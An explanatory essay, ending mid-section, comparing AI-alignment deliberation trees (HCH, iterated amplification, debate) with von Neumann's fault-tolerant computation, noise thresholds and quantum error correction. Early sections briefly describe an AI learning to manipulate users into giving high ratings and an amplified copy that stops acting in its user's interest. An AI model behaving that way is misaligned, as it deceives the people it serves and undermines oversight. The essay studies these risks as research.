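# Fault-tolerant computation as an analogy for deliberation trees

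## What is a deliberation tree, and why would its errors add up?

A deliberation tree is a way of answering a question that is too big for one person. Someone splits the question into subquestions and passes them to other people, who may split them again, until each piece is small enough to answer directly. The answers then go back up the tree, and at each step someone combines a few of them into the answer to a larger piece, until the original question at the root is answered. AI safety researchers took up the idea as a way to supervise AI systems whose work no single human can check. In their proposals, AI models that imitate a human do most of the answering. The overseer is the human or model working at a given node.

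Overseers make mistakes, and they have many chances to make them in a large tree. Computer engineers face a similar problem in fault-tolerant computation, the study of how to get correct results from parts that sometimes fail. Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher who proposed the best-known deliberation trees, has compared the two problems.

### Work that nobody can judge alone

An AI system in training needs some signal of how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a human can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. Neither can judge well enough how an AI designs a city's transit system or manages the security of a large computer network, tasks they call "beyond human scale". Waiting for results would be slow,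 since evidence about a transit system's long-term health takes perhaps ten years to arrive. If the AI is instead rewarded for something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and is capable enough, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Asking the system to explain its answer helps, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) note in *AI safety via debate* that an explained answer can still hide a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, as may any criticism of that criticism. They propose a debate in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, who follows a single line of argument through the tree of possible ones.

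A deliberation tree assigns an overseer to every branch. In the transit case, as Christiano and colleagues sketch it, some overseers compare the cost of two designs, some compare their usefulness, and some look for risks. Below the overseers comparing usefulness, others forecast how many people will ride, and below them, others correct the current ridership figures for measurement problems. The human at the root sees only a handful of conclusions and has to weigh them. That takes facts and also value judgments, such as how much risk to accept or how to trade costs now against costs in thirty years.

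### From one question to HCH

A much smaller case shows the mechanism. Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, imagines a question-answering system, A, that does not know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to A asks it three easier things:

- How does one measure solubility? (By how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.)
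- How much salt dissolves in a litre? (360 grams.)
- How much sugar does? (2 kilograms.)

The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A could not have produced that answer alone, and the person needed no knowledge of chemistry.

Christiano calls this capability amplification, which means using one policy to implement a better one. A policy here is any rule that turns inputs into outputs, so a person's way of answering questions counts. The better policy may take far more time and computing power than the original, as long as it gives better answers.

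The assistants can have assistants of their own. Christiano calls the extreme case HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". For example, a man called Hugh might have a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Nobody can build HCH, because it requires perfect imitation and a tree that may grow without limit. It serves as a target by defining precisely what one person would conclude with unlimited help from copies of themselves.

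If we repeatedly apply amplification, starting with a policy that does nothing, the first round gives a human working alone, the second gives a human who can consult humans working alone, and each further round adds a level to the tree. Christiano argues that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence settles on a fixed point very similar to HCH.

HCH might fall short even if every human in it works flawlessly. In a hard case from Christiano, each human in the tree works for one day and has never learned calculus, and the tree must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding has to be spread across many people who each lack it, yet they must write correct sentences about it. Error correction can't help in this case, because no overseer has made a mistake. It can help only where the plan for splitting the question would work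 if everybody carried it out correctly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes which tasks can be usefully split as still an open question.

### Amplify, distil, repeat

Running a large tree for every question would take too much computation, so developers use distillation. They train a fast model to reproduce the slow tree's answers, and that model can then serve as a node in the next tree. Alternating between running trees and distilling them is called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification.

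Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant to explain the loop. A human first trains a model to do the job as the human would. The model is no smarter than the human, but it is faster, and one can run many copies. So the human gives one copy the client's meeting schedule, another the budget and another the lunch order, then combines the results to make better decisions than the human could alone. A second model learns to imitate the whole team of human and copies. The human then works with copies of the second model, a third model learns to imitate that new team, and so on.

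The version that Christiano and colleagues trained begins with a model that answers at random, which the expert ignores. The model first learns to answer the questions that the expert can answer without help. The expert, now with a slightly useful assistant, can then answer slightly harder ones. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. The decomposition produces training examples, but the model does not run the tree internally and can reach the same answers in some other way.

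Cotra compares the loop with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that taught itself by searching ahead from its own guesses about good moves and then learning to guess what the search would find. The comparison doesn't hold for errors, because the rules of Go determine who won, so a bad habit eventually loses games. Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no such outside objective, and that what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the human splits questions and combines the replies. The next model therefore learns any wrong answers the tree gives.

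### How the errors add up

In the salt and sugar example, if the second reply had been 3,600 grams, with one zero too many, the person at the root would have wrongly concluded that salt was more soluble. Their own reasoning would have been sound, but the error from the level below would have carried through to their answer.

The simplest error model turns this into a general rule. Let ε, the component error rate, be the probability that an overseer errs although every answer that overseer received was right. Assume that overseers err independently, so that one failure does not change the chance of another, and that a single wrong answer spoils everything above it. The root is then right only if every node is right. For a tree of N nodes that has probability (1 − ε)^N, and so the output error, the probability that the final result is wrong, is

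η = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The number of nodes grows quickly with depth. If each node asks b different subquestions (b is the branching factor) and the tree has d levels below the root, the total number of nodes is N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d. With five subquestions per node and three levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 nodes. If overseers err 1% of the time, this tree fails with probability 1 − 0.99^156, or about 79%.

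| Levels below the root | Nodes | Output error when ε is 1% | ε that keeps output error at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 6 | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 31 | 26.8% | 0.34% |
| 3 | 156 | 79.2% | 0.068% |
| 4 | 781 | 99.96% | 0.013% |

While Nε is small, the output error is roughly Nε, so each new level multiplies it by about five. The error flattens out only as it nears 100%. This happens for any component error rate ε above zero, and lowering ε only allows a few more levels before it does.

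In 2016 Christiano illustrated the danger with an example retold in CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, part of an AI safety textbook. In the example, a model behaves in an unintended way 1% of the time. If a process combines ten decisions from such models and any single failure ruins it, the process fails 9.6% of the time. It may be more capable than any one of the models, but it fails nearly ten times as often. Christiano was concerned about a copy that stops acting in its user's interest, which is worse than a wrong figure for salt, but the arithmetic is the same.

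He also warned that repeating the process could quickly push the probability of failure close to 1, even from an exponentially small start. Suppose distillation copies the team's failure rate exactly, and each round again combines ten decisions. If the model initially fails 1% of the time, the failure rate rises to 9.6% after one round and 63% after two, and failure is nearly certain after three. Starting from one failure in a million only delays this. The rate reaches about 10% after five rounds and 63% after six, and failure is nearly certain after seven.

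### How far to trust the simple model

The formula counts steps, whether or not they form a tree, so one person who worked through 156 steps in a row would face the same odds. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives it for a language model that reasons in a single chain: at an error rate of 5% per step, the chance of a wrong result is at most 23% after five steps, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) notes that mistakes in subtasks may corrupt the final answer as recursion deepens, but that a single chain of the same length carries that risk too. Compounding is therefore a poor reason to prefer one long chain to a tree.

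The figures in the chain case are upper limits, reached when errors are independent. Errors that tend to fall on the same questions cause fewer failures in this case. If all 156 overseers failed on the same 1% of questions and no others, the tree would fail 1% of the time instead of 79%.

The other assumption, that one wrong answer spoils everything, is too strong. If the reply about sugar had been 1.8 kilograms, sugar would still have won. *H²R* (2026) reports results on mathematics problems for a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered two intermediate questions before the final one. It got the final question right 57.1% of the time when both intermediate answers were right, 33.3% when only the first was wrong, 38.1% when only the second was wrong, and 23.8% when both were wrong. If one wrong answer spoiled everything, the last three figures would be zero. The measured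 drop probably overstates the harm, since a model tends to get the intermediate questions wrong on problems that are hard anyway.

Still, errors compounded somewhat even in very clean conditions. In one of the toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, the model had to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The task was split into working out half the repetitions, then applying the other half to the result, so two subanswers had to be right. At each extra level of depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level shallower, and the model that learned from it was less accurate again. A hard-coded algorithm stood in for the human in these runs and never chose a bad subquestion or combined subanswers incorrectly, whereas people can be expected to make some of these mistakes.

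One way a designer can respond is to make each part nearly perfect. *The reliability problem in a nutshell*, from Dijkstra's Cry, recounts how the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra applied the same arithmetic to software. If each of N components is right with probability p, the whole program is right with probability at most p^N, so a large program needs p to be very close to 1. To keep the 156-node tree's output error at 10%, each overseer can err only about once in 1,500 judgments, or about once in 7,400 if the tree has one more level. People weighing the merits of a transit plan surely err more often than that.

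Computers also perform vast numbers of steps, any of which can go wrong. Engineers make them dependable despite imperfect parts by building in redundancy and correcting errors along the way, an approach that John von Neumann formalized mathematically in 1952. Christiano hoped that reliability amplification, which combines copies of a mostly reliable agent into a group that fails less often, would play a similar role. But a logic gate has only one right output, while an overseer asked about a transit plan may have many defensible answers, so it is unclear whether the same approach can work for a tree of human judgments.

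## How did von Neumann build a reliable machine from unreliable parts?

The mathematician John von Neumann gave his answer in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, which survive as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Brains were part of the reason to think a reliable machine could be built from unreliable parts. As Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), a brain keeps working remarkably well with large parts of it damaged, while one error in a computer's components, wiring or program typically turns the output to gibberish.

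Shannon points out that running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote only moves the problem to the vote count, which also depends on unreliable parts. One would then need several counts and a vote on the counts, and so on without end.

Von Neumann credited the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann with stimulating his work on the subject. In a recollection published by Web of Stories, Gell-Mann says they wired majority-voting units together randomly and tried to show that adding more units would improve the result exponentially. They assumed the worst possible parts, which were right barely more than half the time. Von Neumann's analysis shows how much more reliable the parts must be.

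### A memory that decays to a coin toss

Von Neumann called his parts "organs", and today we call them logic gates. Each line running into or out of an organ is either on or off. Each time an organ operates, it gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else in the machine. He could assume that ε is below one half, since an organ that is wrong more often than that computes the opposite function correctly more than half the time.

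His first example is a memory made from a single organ whose output feeds back into its own input. Once switched on, it should stay on forever. Let ρₛ be the probability that it is still on after s cycles. It will be on in the next cycle if it is on now and works correctly, or if it is off now and makes an error:

ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½).

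The memory's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε in every cycle. With ε at 1%, the memory is still right about 91% of the time after 10 cycles, 57% after 100 and 51% after 200. Von Neumann stressed that the output's irrelevance is a bigger problem than its incorrectness, because after enough cycles the output has almost nothing to do with the stored value.

In the simple model of a deliberation tree, the output's error rate climbed towards 100% because a wrong answer could never be corrected. On a line with only two states, a second error cancels the first, so the error rate stops rising at 50%. This is no better in practice, because a line that is wrong half the time carries no information.

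Any such machine also has a minimum error probability of ε, because the organ that produces the final output errs with that probability however good its inputs are. Von Neumann first accepted this limit and looked for a way to stop errors from accumulating beyond it. Later in the lectures, he found a way around the limit.

### The majority organ

The tool for the job is the majority organ, which has three inputs and one output and is supposed to output whatever at least two of its inputs carry. Suppose we build three copies of a machine and feed their outputs into a majority organ. All three outputs should be the same, but each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3η²(1 − η), and the chance that all three are wrong is η³. So the majority is wrong with probability

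3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

The organ can fail too. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails. Adding these two cases gives the new output error:

f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

For example, if the three machines are each wrong 5% of the time and the organ fails 0.1% of the time, the vote brings the error down to about 0.8%. One wrong input can't change the majority, and two independent errors rarely coincide because their probability scales roughly with the square of each machine's error rate.

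A long computation needs many such votes, so what matters is where the error ends up when η becomes f(η), then f(f(η)), and so on. It stays put only at a fixed point, where f(η) = η. To find these points, we can factor the difference:

f(η) − η = (1 − 2η)[(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε].

The first factor gives a fixed point at η = ½, the coin toss. The bracket gives two more:

η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

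When ε is below 1/6, an error that starts below one half settles at the smaller of these, η₀. An error that starts above one half moves towards 1 − η₀, because voting also strengthens a majority that is usually wrong. As ε rises to 1/6, η₀ and 1 − η₀ approach each other and merge at one half. Beyond 1/6, the quantity under the root is negative, so only the solution at one half remains, and every starting error drifts towards it, as in the memory loop.

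The table follows a signal that starts out wrong 30% of the time.

| Component error rate ε | After 1 vote | After 5 votes | After 10 votes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 26.1% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 44.3% | 50% |

Von Neumann gave the long-run error for ε = 8% as about 10%, using the approximation ε + 3ε². The exact formula gives 10.7%. Voting can also make a good signal worse. At the same ε, a signal that is wrong only 1% of the time is wrong 8% of the time after a single vote, because the voting organ itself fails that often. Close to the limit, voting still works, but the error settles at a high level, reaching 31% when ε is 15%.

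Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, derives the 1/6 limit from the slope of the voting curve at one half. Suppose each input is right 51% of the time, a lead of one percentage point over a coin toss. A perfect majority organ would increase that lead to 1.5 points, but a real organ's noise then multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ε, as in the memory loop. The vote helps only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/6. Larger votes increase the lead by more, so they tolerate noisier organs. For five inputs, Sun's formula puts the limit at about 23%.

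This rules out Gell-Mann's extreme case for three-input voting units that are barely better than a coin toss, because they lose more of the signal than the vote recovers.

### Three copies at every level

The machine has to compute as well as vote, and the majority organ can do both. If one input is permanently off, the output is on only when both of the others are on, which is the logical "and". If one input is permanently on, the organ computes "or". Von Neumann implemented "not" by representing each proposition with a pair of lines, one for true and one for false, and swapping them.

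An organ can't correct wrong inputs while it is computing with them. The inputs to an "and" may legitimately differ, so an input that disagrees with the others isn't necessarily a mistake. In the worst case any wrong input makes the output wrong, and von Neumann could guarantee only that the output's error probability is at most ε + 3η, where ε is the chance that the organ itself fails and η is the maximum chance that any given input is wrong. A computing step can therefore more than triple the error, and a few in a row would make the result unreliable.

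*Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1988) describes von Neumann's design as layers of gates that compute, alternating with layers that correct errors. The correcting layers slow the machine because signals must pass through them too.

The proof works up from the inputs one level at a time. Assume that every line arriving at some level is wrong with probability at most η₁. Build three copies of everything below that level and let majority organs vote on the results, which brings the error to f(η₁). Then let the next organ compute, which raises it to at most ε + 3f(η₁). If that is no larger than η₁, the next level starts from the same position as this one, and the argument can go on for as many levels as the machine has. The condition is

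ε + 3f(η₁) ≤ η₁.

With ε at 0.41%, an η₁ of 2% satisfies the condition. The vote lowers the error from 2% to 0.53%, and computing raises it to 1.99%, just inside the limit. With ε at 1%, the bound starts at 2%, grows to 4.3% after one level, then to 5.6% and 6.7%, and never settles at a useful value. Von Neumann found that the condition has a usable solution only when ε is below about 0.73%. At that threshold, the error on each line may be as high as 6%.

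Most of the gap between 0.73% and 1/6 comes from the proof's cautious assumption about computing steps and from allowing only one round of voting between them. Von Neumann said that 0.73% had no absolute significance and that more rounds of voting would raise it. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that more voting could raise it to at most 9.47%. With a better computing step, they reached 1/6 for gates that fail with a precisely known probability.

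The more serious objection is the number of organs required. The three inputs to a vote have to err independently, so the copies that feed them can't share parts. Each copy contains votes of its own, which need three copies of everything below them, and so on down to the inputs. A computation μ levels deep therefore needs about 3^μ times as many organs, which is about 59,000 times as many at 10 levels.

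Von Neumann considered 160 levels a reasonable depth even for a conventional calculation. At that depth, the procedure would require about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many organs, which he compared with the number of electrons in the universe. He called the procedure impractical, but it established that, in principle, the error need not grow with the length of the computation.

Engineers can avoid most of these extra parts by tripling a machine only once, or in only a few places. In the triple redundancy that Lyons analyses, each of the three copies can be anything from a single gate to a complete computer. Tripling so sparingly loses the guarantee that the machine stays reliable however deep the computation is, because errors can still build up inside each copy.

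### Bundles in place of single lines

Von Neumann's other construction, multiplexing, replaces each line throughout the machine with a bundle of N lines carrying the same message. If nearly all the lines are on, the bundle means "yes", and if nearly all are off, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A few bad lines don't change the message, and no single organ determines the final result.

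This let him avoid the floor, because the final answer appears on a whole bundle, and the chance that too many of its lines are wrong can be far smaller than ε. But if the user needs the answer on a single line, a last organ has to read the bundle, and the floor returns unless that organ is exceptionally reliable.

To compute with bundles, we replace each organ with N organs working side by side. For example, in a majority operation on bundles of five lines, five organs each take one line from each of the three input bundles. Von Neumann called this group the executive organ because it carries out the operation.

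The executive organ can also concentrate errors, even when every organ in it works perfectly. Suppose two of the input bundles represent "yes" and have four of their five lines on, while the third represents "no" and has none on. The correct result is "yes", but if the faulty lines in the two "yes" bundles go to different organs, two organs receive only one "on" input each, and only three of the five output lines come on. Each "yes" bundle had one wrong line in five, and the output has two. After a few such operations, nobody could tell what the bundle was supposed to represent.

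So each executive organ needs a restoring organ after it. This performs a restoring step, an operation that does no new computing and only pulls a partly corrupted result back towards the right value. In the simplest design, each line of the bundle splits into three, and N majority organs each vote on three of the resulting lines. If a fraction α of the lines are on, and the organs work, the fraction afterwards is about

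α* = 3α² − 2α³.

This is the voting formula applied to a fraction of lines instead of a probability. If 20% of a bundle's lines are wrong, one pass through the restoring organ reduces that to about 10%, and a second pass reduces it to about 3%. The restoring organ works without any record of the bundle's correct value, because it pushes the fraction towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. Von Neumann compared it with amplification in electrical circuits, where some vacuum tubes perform logic and others only restore weakened signals.

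### Why the lines need shuffling

The restoring organ works only if the three lines entering each vote are independent. If the three identical lines produced by splitting one line went into the same majority organ, it would reproduce the original line, including its mistakes. Von Neumann therefore added a box that shuffles the lines after the split and before the vote, so that each organ receives lines with different origins.

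Shuffling matters even more in a machine with loops, where a signal can return to the organ that produced it. Suppose an organ should fire at every second moment. If it misses once, it fires at the wrong moments until another error happens to correct it. Without shuffling, a thousand such loops running side by side would be separate memories, each losing its contents as fast as a single loop would. When the wiring mixes the lines in each cycle, the loops that have kept the correct rhythm can outvote those that have lost it.

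Von Neumann left open the problem of how to shuffle the lines well. A truly random rearrangement is hard to specify in a wiring plan, so he looked for a fixed one that would work as well. He suggested labeling each line with a string of binary digits and moving the last digit to the front, so that line 0110 would connect to position 0011. He thought this should meet the statistical requirements, but he offered that only as a plausible guess.

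How the lines are shuffled affects the calculated reliability of small bundles. *NAND Multiplexing*, part of the documentation for PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic systems, describes an earlier analysis by other researchers. That analysis drew each input at random from the whole bundle, so the same line could come up twice, whereas a true shuffle uses every line exactly once. The two methods give different reliability figures for bundles of 20 lines, but the difference shrinks at 40 and would vanish in an infinitely large bundle.

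### How large the bundles have to be

For his numerical results, von Neumann switched to the Sheffer stroke, now usually called a NAND gate. Its output is off only when both its inputs are on. Since one layer of these gates reverses the message, the restoring organ needs two layers. With perfect gates, it turns a bundle with 90% of its lines on into one with about 96% on, and a bundle with 10% on into one with about 2% on. The two restoring layers and the executive layer together use 3N gates for every gate in the original design.

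He found it best to count a bundle as "yes" when at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" when at most 7% are. With these levels, the gates' ε must be below 1.07%. If ε is higher, the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed value however large the bundle is. This limit is specific to his design. Evans and Pippenger (1998) later showed in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that the exact limit for formulas built from two-input NAND gates is about 8.9%.

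Below the limit, larger bundles help enormously. The number of wrong lines varies by chance, but the typical variation grows only with the square root of N, while the number of wrong lines that the bundle can tolerate grows with N itself. For ε = 0.5%, von Neumann calculated that the safety margin is κ = 0.062√N standard deviations. The probability of a malfunction in one operation is then roughly

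p ≈ e^(−κ²/2) / (κ√(2π)).

With 1,000 lines, the margin is about two standard deviations, and random variation exceeds it fairly often. With 10,000 lines, the margin is 6.2 standard deviations, and random variation almost never exceeds it. An editor of a later edition of the lectures found that von Neumann's printed figures differed somewhat from the results of this formula and recalculated them.

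| Lines in a bundle | Probability of malfunction, von Neumann's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

The corrections make little practical difference, because a slightly larger bundle makes up for them.

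Von Neumann applied the figures to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. If every tube erred 0.5% of the time, the machine would make about 2.5 million errors a second. He wanted it to run for eight hours between errors. In that time the tubes operate about 1.4 × 10¹³ times, so the chance of a malfunction in each operation can be at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. He interpolated in his table and arrived at bundles of 14,000 lines.

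Multiplying the tubes by 14,000 would give 35 million, or 105 million counting the restoring layers. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time. But making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. He needed bundles of only 28,000 lines even for a rough model of the human nervous system, with 10¹³ parts and one serious error in 10,000 years.

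The required bundle size grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a computation can become much longer while the bundles grow only a little. This is the great advantage over tripling at every level. Von Neumann's argument was partly heuristic, and the lectures give the main numerical results without the full calculation. According to Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, R. L. Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov later proved the estimate rigorously, showing that a network of L perfect gates can be replaced by one with on the order of L log L noisy gates.

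### Failures that depend on each other

All of these results depend on organs failing independently. When von Neumann introduced this assumption, he described an alternative in which malfunctions depend on the state of the network and on each other. He called the alternative "a good deal more realistic", but chose the simpler assumption "for the present occasion". Near the end of the lectures, he also called a constant ε unrealistic, since an organ's chance of failing may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and may differ from one organ to the next, but he did not attempt the harder calculation.

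The majority organ shows how much depends on independence. Its benefit comes from the fact that two of three inputs are rarely wrong at once. Suppose instead that the three inputs are always right or wrong together. The majority is then wrong with probability η, and the error after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)η.

This is the formula for the memory loop. The vote corrects nothing and the organ adds its own noise, so repeated voting drives the signal toward a coin toss for any ε above zero. Multiplexing has the same weakness. If one cause makes every line in a bundle wrong, the shuffle has no correct lines to mix in, and the restoring organ will preserve the wrong message.

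Some kinds of dependence between failures are less damaging. In the alternative that von Neumann set aside, failures could influence each other, but each organ would fail with probability at most ε whatever the state of the network. Pippenger later used a similar condition, that every gate works with at least a certain probability whatever the other gates do, and showed that alternating computation and correction still succeeds if that probability is high enough. The condition excludes a sudden voltage drop that makes all the tubes fail together, because once some have failed, the others almost certainly have too.

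## What do the threshold theorems prove, and what do they assume?

Von Neumann's limits of 0.73%, 1.07% and 1/6 apply only to particular designs. A better design might tolerate noisier gates. For decades nobody could rule out one that worked at every error rate below one half, because a proof has to cover every possible way of wiring gates together, including networks that work only because their gates are noisy. Pippenger ruled out such a design for tree-shaped networks in 1988.

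### Formulas and circuits

In a circuit, the output of one gate can feed any number of other gates, as long as no signal loops back. In a formula, every output feeds only one other gate, so the network is a tree with the inputs at its leaves and the result at its root. We can turn any circuit into a formula by copying each shared gate, and everything that feeds into it, for each place that uses its output. The formula may be enormously larger than the circuit. Von Neumann's tripling produces formulas, and his multiplexing produces circuits.

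A deliberation tree has the shape of a formula if each subanswer goes only to the overseer who asked for it. If overseers can also look up answers that others have already received, it becomes a circuit. Sharing answers saves work, but it also lets one wrong answer reach many overseers. Pippenger's proof covers only formulas because it requires the inputs to each gate to err independently, and inputs that depend on the same gate may err together.

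"Reliable" has a weak meaning in these theorems. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, Evans and Schulman (2003) require only that noisy networks can compute every Boolean function (one with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output) with an error probability no higher than some fixed value below one half. A network that is wrong 45% of the time qualifies, provided that the error rate doesn't approach 50% as the functions get larger.

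### How noise uses up information

The impossibility proofs are based on tracking information through the network. When all but one of a function's n inputs are fixed so that the result depends on the remaining bit, the output can be correct more often than a coin toss only if it carries some information about that bit. That information has to pass through noisy gates to reach the output.

Sun works through the version of this argument that Evans and Schulman developed for circuits. A gate with error rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it. More paths can make up for the loss, but if each gate has at most k inputs, the number of paths grows at most k-fold with each layer. Adding up the information that the output can carry about each of the n inputs in turn gives a total, in bits, of at most

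[k(1 − 2ε)²]^d

for a circuit d layers deep. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the total never exceeds one bit, however deep the circuit is, and the n inputs have to share it. For a function that depends on 1,000 inputs, no such circuit can guarantee being right more than about 51.9% of the time. Reliable computation therefore requires

ε < ½ − 1/(2√k).

Pippenger's original bound for formulas was weaker, at ½ − 1/(2k). Tomás Feder extended it to circuits, and Evans and Schulman later tightened it to the form above. For three-input gates, the improvement lowered the limit from 33.3% to 21.1%.

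The same inequality shows that noise slows computation down. A reliable circuit for a function of very many inputs has to be at least 4% deeper than the shallowest possible network of perfect three-input gates if ε is 1%, and at least 68% deeper if ε is 10%.

The limit for noisy computation is below one half, but people can communicate reliably over a line that flips each bit with any probability below one half if they add enough redundancy. Pippenger traced the difference to communication theory's assumption that the sender and receiver can do unlimited computation without errors. In a noisy computer, the parts that correct errors also fail, so a gate has to remove more error than it introduces.

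### The exact thresholds

For formulas, theorists know exactly where the limit lies for several kinds of gate. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the true threshold for three-input gates of every type, so von Neumann's majority organ is as good as any. Evans and Schulman extended the result to every odd number of inputs k:

β_k = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 3 this gives 1/2 − 2/(3 × 2) = 1/6.

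Evans and Schulman's proof that nothing works above β_k starts with the simplest task, remembering one bit for L steps. The obvious method is to repeatedly take a majority of k independent copies. Above β_k, each vote makes the signal worse, and Evans and Schulman show that no other gate can do better. Computing a function of many inputs involves the same task, because the formula has to be deep and at least one input must pass through many gates. For example, if three-input gates err 20% of the time, any formula that depends on 82 or more inputs is wrong at least 35% of the time for some setting of those inputs. This error rate approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

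Gates with an even number of inputs are harder to analyse because votes can tie. Evans and Pippenger had found a noise limit of about 8.86% for NAND gates, but another two-input gate, or a mixture of several, might have tolerated more noise. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no combination of the 16 possible two-input gates can. The threshold is exactly (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856%.

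| Inputs per gate | Pippenger's and Feder's limit | Evans and Schulman's limit for circuits | Exact threshold for formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 27.6% | 23.3% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 33.3% | 29.7% |

Every formula is also a circuit, so the threshold for circuits must lie between the values in the last two columns. Unger conjectured that, for two-input gates, circuits have the same threshold as formulas.

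These percentages are well above the 1% error rate in the earlier examples of deliberation trees, but a formula whose gates err that often will also often be wrong. Its error rate is at least that of its last gate, so a formula whose nine-input gates err 29% of the time is wrong at least 29% of the time. The positive half of the theorem also assumes that every gate fails with the same fixed probability. Nobody will know an overseer's error rate that precisely, and it will surely vary from question to question.

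### What reliability costs

Von Neumann estimated that replacing L perfect gates takes on the order of L log L noisy ones. No smaller order is possible for some functions, such as parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. Dobrushin and Ortyukov claimed this limit in 1977, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found questionable steps in their argument and replaced it in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991).

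The new proof treats part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires, so that each wire delivers the wrong bit with some probability δ. If an input enters the network on m wires, all m are wrong with probability δ^m, and no later gate can recover the bit. The network loses about nδ^m of its n inputs this way, and losing one reverses the parity. If δ is 1% and a million inputs each have three wires, the network loses one input on average. With a trillion inputs, each needs six wires to keep the average loss at one. The number of wires per input must therefore grow with the logarithm of n.

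Parity is an extreme case because changing any input always changes the answer. In *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, Gács and Gál (1994) proved more generally that a reliable circuit needs on the order of s log s gates if, at some setting of the inputs, changing any one of s inputs would change the answer. But Pippenger and colleagues note that for a broad class of functions, multiplying the number of gates by a constant is enough, however large the function is. The redundancy needed for reliability depends partly on how easily one wrong input can change the result, and the designer of a deliberation tree has some control over how easily that happens.

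### Finding an error without reading the data

Quantum computers need error correction even more than von Neumann's vacuum tubes did. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can hold a combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. It is often a single particle, and its surroundings easily disturb it.

Voting on copies doesn't work for qubits, as Gottesman explains in *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2009). An unknown quantum state can't be copied, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1, leaving only one of the two. Qubits can also drift by any small amount. An ordinary digital circuit returns each signal to the nearer of 0 and 1 after every step, but a qubit has no fixed pair of values to return to.

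A quantum code solves these problems by spreading one qubit's information over several. In the simplest case, three qubits hold the state α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. If one of them flips, it differs from the other two, and two comparisons are enough to find it.

| First and second qubits | Second and third qubits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | No qubit flipped |
| Differ | Agree | The first flipped |
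| Differ | Differ | The second flipped |
| Agree | Differ | The third flipped |

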